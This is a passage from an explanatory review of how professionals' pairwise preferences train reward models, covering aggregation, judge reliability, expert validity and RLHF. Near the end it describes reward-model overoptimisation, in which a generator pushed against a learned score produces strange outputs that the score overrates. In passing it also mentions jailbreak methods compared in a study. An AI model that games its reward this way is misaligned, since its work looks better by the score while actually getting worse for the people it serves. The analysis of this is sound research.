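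| Model | Choices it learned from | Average pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UIClip without further training | none | 55.1% |
| Pooled, small | 360 from all designers | 56.7% |
| Pooled, full | 7,200 from all designers | 57.5% |
| Personal | 360 from one designer | 60.2% |

The personal models thus did better than a pooled model trained on 20 times as much data. But the 7,200 choices in that data came from 20 people judging the same 360 pairs, so the pooled model was trained on no more screens than each personal model. The result doesn't show how it would do with 7,200 different pairs.

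The pooled model predicted the exact answer, including its strength, more often (41.2% against 34.4%). This is probably weak evidence about taste, because three quarters of all answers were a plain "better". A model that got 57.5% of the winners right and never predicted "much better" would score about 43%.

All these models are also far from the limit that disagreement sets. The average agreement implies that the majority's favourite matches somewhere between 64% and 77% of individual choices. A pooled model that recognised the majority's favourite more reliably could therefore beat these personal models. The advantage of personal examples was already smaller with GPT-5 as the judge, which reached 58.9% accuracy with eight examples from the designer and 57.6% with eight examples averaged over all designers.

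*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports identical agreement figures. It also has 20 designers, 600 pairs, 106 contested pairs, 1,378 written reasons and the same example screens. The dataset is almost certainly the same one, although the paper calls it new, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about how much designers disagree. A revised version of the 2026 paper describes the judges as ranging from students to people in design-related jobs, so some may have had less experience than "professional" suggests.

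The 2026 paper does add a new way to predict the choices. The researchers treated each designer in turn as a newcomer and predicted their choices from the other 19 designers' choices on similar pairs. At first, all 19 counted equally. The program then asked the newcomer up to eight questions and gave more weight to designers who would probably have answered the same way. If one designer had an 80% chance of giving the newcomer's answer and another had 20%, the first one's weight relative to the second's would quadruple.

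This method predicted 61.1% of the newcomer's choices before any questions and 62.1% after eight, so nearly all of its accuracy came from other people's judgements. Even without the questions, it did slightly better than the personal models of 2025. These results suggest that a model has to learn what most designers like before personal differences matter much. They don't show that pooling is better, because the methods differ and UIClip without further training also scored slightly higher in the second paper.

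Peng, Das and colleagues also had 12 new people compare freshly generated screens. Screens that the new method selected won 60.4% of their comparisons, while screens that a language model selected using the person's written description of their taste won 50.9%. But no method in this test used the designers' judgements without the eight personal answers, so we can't tell how much those answers contributed.

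### What pooling does to disagreement

A pooled model is trained without information about who made each choice. Suppose 12 of 20 designers always prefer light screens and 8 always prefer dark ones. The model learns that light screens win 60% of the time, just as it would if all 20 designers were undecided and each chose the light screen 60% of the time. But a company that always uses light screens would disappoint eight designers every time in the first case, while hardly any of the undecided designers would mind which screen it used.

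Pooling can even hide preferences completely. Suppose three designers rank three screens as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 | A | B | C |
| Designer 2 | B | C | A |
| Designer 3 | C | A | B |

Each designer is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B (designers 1 and 3), B to C (designers 1 and 2), and C to A (designers 2 and 3). Each screen wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, as if nobody had a preference. More votes don't change these scores if the three rankings remain equally common.

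Such majority cycles are a classic problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that no perfect method exists, but that restricting which preferences people can have avoids some of the problems. For example, suppose the screens differ only in how much they show at once, and every designer likes a screen less the further it is from their ideal density. An odd number of such designers can't produce a majority cycle. This is no longer guaranteed once colour and imagery also matter, as they did in DesignPref. Every designer judged all six pairs among four screens, so cycles could be counted from the data, but Peng, Bigham and Wu don't report a count.

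### A pooled score is a Borda count

Pooling usually does produce a ranking, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which one. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects a choice but isn't in the model's input, such as who the judge is or which criterion she has in mind. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices ranks items by their Borda count. This voting rule orders options by how often people prefer them to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.

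This is because the best-fitting scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An item with a higher score has a better predicted chance of beating every opponent, so it has more predicted wins. Ranking the items by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

Suppose five chemists compare three molecules. Three chemists rank the molecules A, B, C by how easy each is to make. The other two rank them B, C, A by how strongly each acts on the target. The table shows how often each molecule wins.

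| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model ranks B first, although three of the five chemists prefer A to B. B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If the team had left C out, A would have come first without any chemist changing their mind about A or B.

B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the team may not realise that the formula has produced a compromise, or that adding a weak candidate can change the winner. The chemists could also exploit the rule. If two of the three who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 50% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose choices train a model have an incentive to misreport them in this way.

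*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a ranking that depends on what the team happened to compare. Two groups of judges rank three answers, and raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two in the ranking, even though each group's preferences stay fixed.

They also object that the Borda count favours mediocre options. Suppose three people judge a long, a medium and a short summary. The first person values them at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. But two of the three people prefer the medium summary to the long one, and two prefer it to the short one. If they always choose the summary they value more, the medium one wins 67%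 of its comparisons and comes first. If their choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, it wins only 50.3% but still comes first.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether one person's 4 is worth four times another person's 1. The designers used "much better" very differently, which suggests we can't take this for granted. If the numbers aren't comparable, it seems fair to choose the summary that most people prefer to each of the others.

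A team that does want the highest average value can't get it from anonymous choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of such choices contains enough information. Knowing which choices came from the same person allows a partial correction, because it shows how much preferences vary between people. Recording who made each choice takes almost no effort, so teams have little reason to leave it out.

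Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model for data that don't record who made each judgement. It estimates a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that judges used different criteria. They tested the model on choices between chatbot answers, where some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It detected the conflict without data on which criterion each person had used.

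### Estimating each judge's reliability

Some disagreement is simply carelessness. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, deal with it by estimating each judge's reliability together with the scores. They add a number β to the Bradley–Terry formula for each judge *k*:

P(*i* chosen over *j* by judge *k*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β<sub>*k*</sub>(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

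If two items' scores differ by 2, a judge with a β of 1 picks the better one 88% of the time. A judge with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a β of −1 picks the worse item 88% of the time. The program alternates between estimating each judge's β from how well their choices fit the current scores and recalculating the scores, with more weight on judges whose β is far from zero. It needs no test questions with known answers.

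On real data, the gains over the plain Bradley–Terry model were small. In one dataset, about 4,000 online workers had judged which of two faces was older, and the share of pairs the scores ordered correctly rose from 79.0% to 79.2%. In another, workers had compared how difficult texts were to read, and the share rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The organisers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test pairs, which may explain the tiny improvement there. The method helped much more when the researchers added artificial workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately chose wrongly.

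*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula to train AI systems for simulated robot tasks. All its experts are also simulated, and some tend to prefer the worse behaviour. The program can give these experts a negative β, which reverses their choices and makes them useful evidence. In a simplified test, it recovered the right ranking in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one was opposed, but never when one was reliable and three were opposed.

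This failure follows from the formula. If we reverse the sign of every score and every β, the minus signs cancel and all the probabilities stay the same, so the choices fit both versions equally well. The program starts by treating everyone as equally reliable, so the larger group determines which version it produces. Hosseini and colleagues call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

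Faces have true ages and texts have official reading levels, so researchers can check who was right. No such check exists for whether a screen should be sparse or dense. Suppose 15 of 20 designers prefer sparse screens, 5 prefer dense ones, and the pairs differ mainly in density. The program would give the five a negative β and then treat each of their votes for a dense screen as further evidence that sparse screens are better.

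More commonly, a designer probably disagrees with the others on only some pairs. Suppose Ana agrees with the majority about readability but firmly prefers denser screens, so she picks the majority's favourite on 60% of pairs. Ben hardly looks at the screens and happens to pick it just as often. If the score gap is 1 on every pair, the program gives both a β of about 0.4. The program then reduces Ana's influence as much as Ben's, although her choices show a real preference.

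The researchers could tell Ana and Ben apart by showing them some pairs again. Ana would repeat nearly all her choices, while Ben would repeat only about 52% of his (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Twenty repeated pairs would usually be enough. The researchers should swap the two screens' positions the second time, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise seem perfectly consistent. Ana's consistency would show that her disagreement isn't just noise, although she could still be wrong.

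The chemists at Novartis agreed with themselves clearly more than with each other, so they probably have somewhat different tastes. The designers kept 92.7% of their choices on the contested pairs when they wrote their reasons, but they could see what they had chosen before, so we can't make the same comparison for them. The success of the personal models suggests that some of the differences are stable, though it doesn't show what share.

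### A pooled model, a personal model or a panel

A pooled model makes sense when everyone will receive the same output and professionals largely share a standard, as the designers did for forms. It needs few choices from each person and can serve people who have not made any yet. Its main weakness is that it applies a voting rule that perhaps nobody has discussed. People who answer more questions also get more influence unless the team corrects for it. A pooled model would have found little consensus to learn from in the Novartis chemists' 2012 judgements of fragments.

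A personal model is more suitable when one person will use the output, such as a designer who wants drafts in her own style. Her choices have to be consistent, and she needs the patience to make enough of them. The designers needed about 90 minutes for their 600 choices, and Peng, Bigham and Wu didn't test how many would have been enough. Starting from other people's judgements and adjusting for hers reduces the work, but adjusting with eight answers improved predictions by less than one percentage point. A personal model also learns her mistakes. Mistakes matter little in the colour of a screen but a great deal in a diagnosis, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor trained the software.

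With a panel, the team keeps separate scores for several professionals, or for groups with similar views, and looks at all of them before choosing. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes a related method that treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals. It looks for Pareto-optimal options, meaning that no alternative would be better for one group without being worse for another. In the example with the five chemists, this rules out C because both groups prefer B. A and B remain, and the project team can decide whether ease of synthesis or activity matters more at this stage.

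A pooled score would have hidden that decision. A panel is therefore useful when the disagreement reflects a real trade-off and somebody has the authority to settle it. But it requires enough choices from each member or group, and the result depends on who is on the panel. It also can't produce a single winner without a further rule, which is inconvenient when a program has to score thousands of outputs.

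A team can find out which of these approaches suits its professionals before collecting most of the data. It could have all of them judge the same hundred pairs, then show each person twenty of those pairs again. If people match their own earlier choices hardly more often than they match their colleagues' choices, there are few stable differences for a personal model or a panel to learn, and the team may as well pool the choices.

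## Do professionals' judgements predict what turns out well?

A pooled model, a personal model and a panel reproduce professionals' preferences, but none of them shows whether the preferred molecule or screen turns out well. High agreement doesn't show this either, because a shared mistake can raise agreement.

Suppose the chemists at one company rate molecules, and each rating is the molecule's real quality plus random day-to-day variation. At a second company, every rating also includes a liking for familiar-looking molecules, although familiarity is unrelated to quality. If these parts are independent and vary equally, the correlations are as follows.

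| What the ratings contain | Two chemists with each other | One chemist with real quality | Average of many chemists with real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and random variation | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Quality, random variation and a shared liking for the familiar | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The chemists at the second company agree with each other more than those at the first, but their judgements are less accurate. Averaging the judgements of more chemists there raises accuracy to at most 0.71, because it removes random variation but not the preferences they share. Someone who measured only agreement would think the second company had the better chemists.

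### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their seemingly contradictory lines of research. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who made good decisions very quickly. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that indicate what will happen, and the professional must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also see a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

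Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions, because babies with infections show early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Some nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

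Stock trading fails the first condition, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that could predict its future price. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail it too, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he had suspected. Drug companies may face a milder version. If a company makes only the molecules its chemists like, its successes will all have features that chemists like, and nobody will learn how the rejected molecules would have done. Approved drugs come out of this process, which is another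 reason MolSkill's ability to recognise them can't replace the missing test against project outcomes.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed much of the contradiction to which professions researchers studied. Some mainly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and others studied experts on things that stay the same, such as physicists. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Outcomes in the first group tend to be more predictable, and feedback is better.

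Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. A chemist may well be a good judge of whether her colleagues can make a molecule, since she finds out fairly quickly whether they succeeded. She is probably a worse judge of whether it will become a drug, which takes years and depends on much that the structure doesn't show. Answers to a vague question about which molecule to follow up mix the two judgements, and so does the resulting score.

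Professionals can't easily tell their good intuitions from their bad ones. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless as predictions, but he still felt that he could predict how candidates would do. A designer's "much better" is therefore weak evidence that a screen will work well for its users.

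### The lens model

Psychologists often analyse the link between judgement and outcome with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A chemist can't see how a molecule will perform. She sees cues, such as its size and its rings, and judges from those. The outcome also depends on the cues, so her accuracy depends on whether she gives them the right weights. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard equation:

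*r* = *G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub>* + *C* √((1 − *R<sub>e</sub>*²)(1 − *R<sub>s</sub>*²))

- *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- *R<sub>e</sub>* is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the task is.
- *R<sub>s</sub>* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them. It measures her consistency.
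- *G* is the correlation between these two weighted sums, and shows how well her weights match the right ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge uses something valid that the sums miss.

Suppose the cues can predict how well a molecule dissolves with a correlation of 0.8, and the chemist's weights are only partly right, so *G* is 0.625. The consistent part of her judgement then has a correlation of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.50 with the outcome. Because she is sometimes tired or distracted, her ratings have a correlation of only 0.8 with that consistent part. If the rest of her ratings is pure noise, *C* is zero, and her ratings have a correlation of 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 with the outcome.

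A program that copies her weights and applies them the same way every time reaches a correlation of 0.50. If ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, she would pick the better of two random molecules about 63% of the time, and the program about 67%. The program has no information beyond her ratings and the cues, so it does better only because it is consistent.

The program also reproduces her mistakes. If she gives too much weight to familiar rings, the program does too, and more consistently. A perfect copy of one chemist at the invented second company would improve on her 0.58 but could not exceed 0.71. Pooling many chemists' judgements can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes they all make.

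The chemist can still predict better than the program if the part of her ratings that the program doesn't reproduce helps predict the outcome. She may notice something that isn't among the listed cues, or combine cues in a way that a weighted sum can't represent. In this example, she would do better than the program if *C* were above about 0.28.

### How often models beat their judges

Lewis Goldberg tested the idea in 1970 with 29 clinicians and the personality test profiles of 861 patients. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the clinicians judged from the profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg modelled each clinician by estimating the weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then compared the clinicians' judgements of new cases with the models' predictions. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

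Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers with 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, compared with 0.64 for models of the judges. The judges' average consistency was 0.80. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its figures may differ slightly.

The 0.64 probably overstates how well the models predict, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the equation and did not test the models on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

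Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, though they often faced less predictable tasks. The unexplained part of experts' ratings was more informative, with an average *C* of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting each group's averages into the equation gives an accuracy of about 0.48 for experts and 0.50 for their models, compared with 0.54 for novices and 0.67 for their models. These figures are rough because an average of products differs from a product of averages. They suggest that a weighted sum is only slightly more accurate than the expert it models, since it removes her noise but also leaves out what she knows beyond the listed cues, which may include much of what she can't articulate.

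A reward model trained on professionals' choices is also a model of judges, and could likewise predict outcomes better than they do. A neural network that takes in a whole molecule or text might also keep some of the information that a weighted sum discards. When outcomes are available, though, learning from them directly is usually better. The best weighted sums of the cues had an average correlation of 0.79 with the outcomes, compared with 0.64 for models of the judges.

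In the same data, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their judgements. Telling them how the cues relate to the outcome helped more. A company that wants better judgements from its chemists should therefore probably show them which features were associated with success across many molecules, as well as how each molecule did.

### Neuroscientists and the true result

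Pairwise comparison allows a simple test of validity, in which professionals choose between two items and the researchers already know the right answer. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built such a test from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each question paired an original abstract with a version that had the same background and methods but a different result. For example, an increase might become a decrease, or two brain regions might swap roles.

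The researchers analysed answers from 171 people with an average of 10 years' experience in neuroscience, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. Each judged nine items, and the researchers excluded any abstract that a participant recognised. The participants picked the true result 63.4% of the time, so their intuition had some validity. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66.2%, for the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item.

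Confident answers were more often right. This is compatible with Kahneman and Klein, who say only that the link between confidence and accuracy is not consistently strong.

Language models released in 2022 and 2023 scored 81.4% on average, a figure now mainly of historical interest. The researchers measured how well a model predicted the text of each version of an abstract, and counted the better-predicted version as its choice. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results, so they evidently used the background and methods too. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on the test, so a high score does not show that a model reasons as a neuroscientist does.

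The test is also somewhat artificial, because a neuroscientist deciding which experiment to run faces a different choice. The wrong answer is an edited abstract, not a result anybody obtained, and the right answer is only what the journal published, which may not hold up when others repeat the study.

### AI researchers and the better idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a language model past its safety training. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. The judges read a description of each method without its results.

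The human test used 45 pairs on five topics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Twenty-five researchers took part, five for each topic, and 68% of them had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each of their 222 valid judgements.

| Who chose | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
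| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority did no better than chance. The 60.0% is too favourable to the researchers, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic using their results on these same pairs. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy on questions like these could be from about 35 to 63%, and the AI system's from about 50 to 77%. The pairs may also have been unusually hard, since the same system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585.

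Individual researchers matched the majority on 75.1% of their judgements, a figure Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a major AI conference. The researchers agreed only a little more than chance would produce. Each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

They did share at least one mistake. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, and found that the complexity often misled people. Other teams could test for a shared bias in the same way, by picking a feature that professionals may overvalue, collecting pairs in which the item with more of it turned out worse, and checking whether professionals' accuracy on those pairs falls below 50%. They would need known outcomes for only a small set of pairs.

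Benchmark results can also be biased, because the people who report them have usually proposed one of the competing methods and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. The AI system could have learned to pick winners by recognising the favoured method. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers divided the test pairs by whether the newer or the longer idea had won, and by 289 other differences that a language model had proposed. For only 34 of the 289 did accuracy fall below 62% on the pairs where the difference pointed to the losing idea.

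They also tried the system on 33 unpublished pairs, each consisting of a new idea and an existing method, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). The article doesn't report how often the existing method won, so always picking the existing method might have done as well.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran a larger test, without human judges, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on a benchmark. They trained a fairly small language model on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The two ideas in a pair could come from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided because other differences between the experiments, such as their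 settings, could decide the winner.

In both studies, the most accurate models gave an answer without explaining it. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.35% when Mule and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning first, and from 77% to 48% when Wen and colleagues trained their model on explanations it had written itself. Wen and colleagues suspect that those explanations were often unsound, so this doesn't show that giving reasons is harmful in itself.

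Both teams also trained their models on experimental results rather than on what researchers preferred. The researchers' majority votes on the 45 pairs would have been a poor substitute, since they were wrong slightly more often than right.

### Ratings before and after the work

Reviewers often have to rate an idea before anybody has tried it. To test how well such ratings predict the outcome, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one NLP idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers were assigned at random to ideas within their preferred topics, were not told the source, and could change experimental details but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source, wrote 181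 reviews of the finished projects. Other reviewers had already rated the written ideas in an earlier study. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

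Before the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards they scored slightly lower, though with so few ideas this difference could be chance. It is more certain that the AI ideas' scores fell further, because the gap between the two groups' falls was significant on every measure. Anyone who had used the first ratings to decide which ideas to fund would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better projects.

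Si and colleagues report that the correlation between an idea's ratings before and after was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. So although the average ratings of human ideas hardly changed, apart from the overall score, this does not mean that reviewers could tell which human ideas would succeed. With samples of 19 and 24 ideas and a handful of reviewers for each idea, noise alone would weaken any correlation, so reviewers may have somewhat more foresight than these figures suggest.

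The large drop for AI ideas may have occurred because reviewers relied on cues that don't work for them. Reviewers have learned from human proposals which signs go with a good project. If a language model's weak ideas can show the same signs, reviewers' experience will mislead them until they have seen the results of many such ideas. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, it would be a particular concern for a company that trains a score on its professionals' judgements of human work and then applies that score to AI output.

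The final ratings are also judgements, although the reviewers could see experimental results and code. The study overlaps with the work of Wen and colleagues, whose 33 unpublished pairs almost certainly come from the same project.

### Validity without an outcome

No journal will later publish a true result against which to check a judgement of a page layout or a short story. Kahneman and Klein write that researchers who study experts in the field, and face a similar difficulty, usually rely on the judgement of peers but also ask for evidence that the consensus reflects success. For example, fire officers may say that a fire would not have spread as far if a certain captain had been there. Nobody measures captains on a common scale, but limiting the spread of a fire is still an objective success.

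Design and prose often have partial outcomes of this kind. A company can measure whether people find the right button on a screen, or whether readers can answer questions about a text. The study of GCSE essays used pupils' later results, although some of those were themselves teachers' marks. Partial outcomes show only whether professionals are right about the part that can be measured. A designer's choices may predict how quickly people finish a task without reliably predicting whether they will enjoy using the app.

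A fuller judgement could also serve as the outcome, as the reviews of finished projects did for research ideas. For example, an editor could choose between two story openings in a minute, and a month later other editors could read both complete stories without knowing her choice. If her quick choices predict their considered ones, her quick choices are valid in a limited but useful sense. Some bias may remain, because the other editors may share her taste.

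How well professionals' judgements predict outcomes also depends on whom the work is for. If a story is meant for children, their reactions are an outcome, and editors who agree perfectly with each other can still predict those reactions wrongly. If the work is meant for other professionals, as with a design portfolio, their preference may be the outcome itself. Agreement among the judges is then much closer to validity, provided that they are a fair sample of the people who will see the work.

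When none of these checks is possible, a team can still test whether the judgements are stable and whether recognised professionals choose differently from beginners. Neither test shows that the professionals choose better, so it is more accurate to call the score a prediction of what these professionals would prefer than a measure of quality.

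## Can such judgements train an AI system to produce better work?

A reward model that predicts what professionals would prefer can rank existing work, but many developers also want to use it to change what an AI system produces. They adjust a generator, which is a model that writes texts or designs screens or molecules, to produce more work that the reward model scores highly. Professionals judge only the first few hundred or thousand items. After that, the reward model does the scoring, and it may score hundreds of thousands of outputs that no professional will ever see.

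Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of this method in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and chose the clip in which the program did better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the program to score higher on that model. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would struggle to define with a formula.

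### The training procedure

Training usually proceeds as follows:

1. Professionals choose between pairs of items, and the developers train a reward model on the choices.
2. The developers freeze the reward model, so that it no longer changes.
3. The generator produces several outputs for each request, and the reward model scores them.
4. A training program makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.
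5. The developers repeat steps 3 and 4 with new requests.

A common method for step 4 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with the others for the same request. Suppose four research ideas score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so the program makes ideas like the one that scored 3 more likely and ideas like the one that scored 1 less likely. The two that scored 2 have no effect. Only differences within the group affect training, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score doesn't matter.

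If the developers only wanted a high score, the generator could change without limit. They therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use an objective of this kind. Without a technical limit on the size of each step, it amounts to finding the generator π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

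- *x* is a request and *y* is an output that the generator produces for it.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that output, and E stands for the average over many requests and outputs.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the generator as it was before this training.
- *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the generator has moved. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If every output the generator now produces was ten times less likely before training, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.
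- β sets how much the distance counts. A large β keeps the generator close to its starting point, and a β of 0 removes the penalty.

The penalty makes sense because the reward model learned from a limited range of work. Its scores are fairly reliable for similar work but untested for work that is very different.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Suppose an app-screen generator usually produces ordinary screens, sometimes good ones, and one time in a thousand a strange one. The reward model gives an ordinary screen 1 point, a good one 2 and a strange one 4. Designers would agree with the first two scores but give the strange screen 0. The reward model overrates it because its training data contained no strange screens. The generator that best satisfies the objective multiplies each screen's original probability by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales the results so they add up to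 100%.

| Penalty weight β | Ordinary | Good | Strange | Average learned score | Average by designers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 3.92 | 0.07 |

Training improves the screens when the penalty β is 1. With weaker penalties, the learned score keeps rising while the screens get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation. A team that looked only at the learned score would choose the worst of these generators.

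Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. Asking people about every output would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained other reward models on its choices and optimised generators against those. As optimisation continued, the true score first rose and then fell. They measured the distance *d* from the starting model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they picked the highest-scoring of *n* outputs, the true score roughly followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *a* reflects the early gain and *b* the later damage. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, picking from about 150 outputs would be best, and picking from 20,000 would be about as good as picking from six.

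Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The penalty on distance worked much like stopping training earlier, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the score. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The same problem occurred with professionals' judgements when pushing the MolSkill score too high produced odd or invalid molecules, but those are easy to spot. A research idea that only sounds good is harder to detect because nobody knows yet whether it works.

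### TIGER and the taste of two researchers

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained models to generate research ideas that suited individual researchers. Five language models each wrote one idea for each of 400 requests for ideas that people had submitted to an AI service, for a total of 2,000. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. They saw the ideas for each request together and didn't know which model had written which. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored the ideas, and the study treated them as additional researchers.

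The training program converted each person's ratings into target shares. For example, ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 for five ideas became shares of about 85%, 12%, 2%, 2% and 0.2%. The program then adjusted the reward model until its scores gave similar shares. For two ideas, the target shares follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in ratings doubled. A second term in the training objective, with less weight, fitted the model's scores to the ratings themselves.

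For each researcher, Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 320 requests and tested it on the other 80. They counted only pairs of ideas that the researcher had rated differently.

| Whose ratings the model had to predict | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings | Trained on a language model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4 to 67.1% |
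| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8 to 62.0% |

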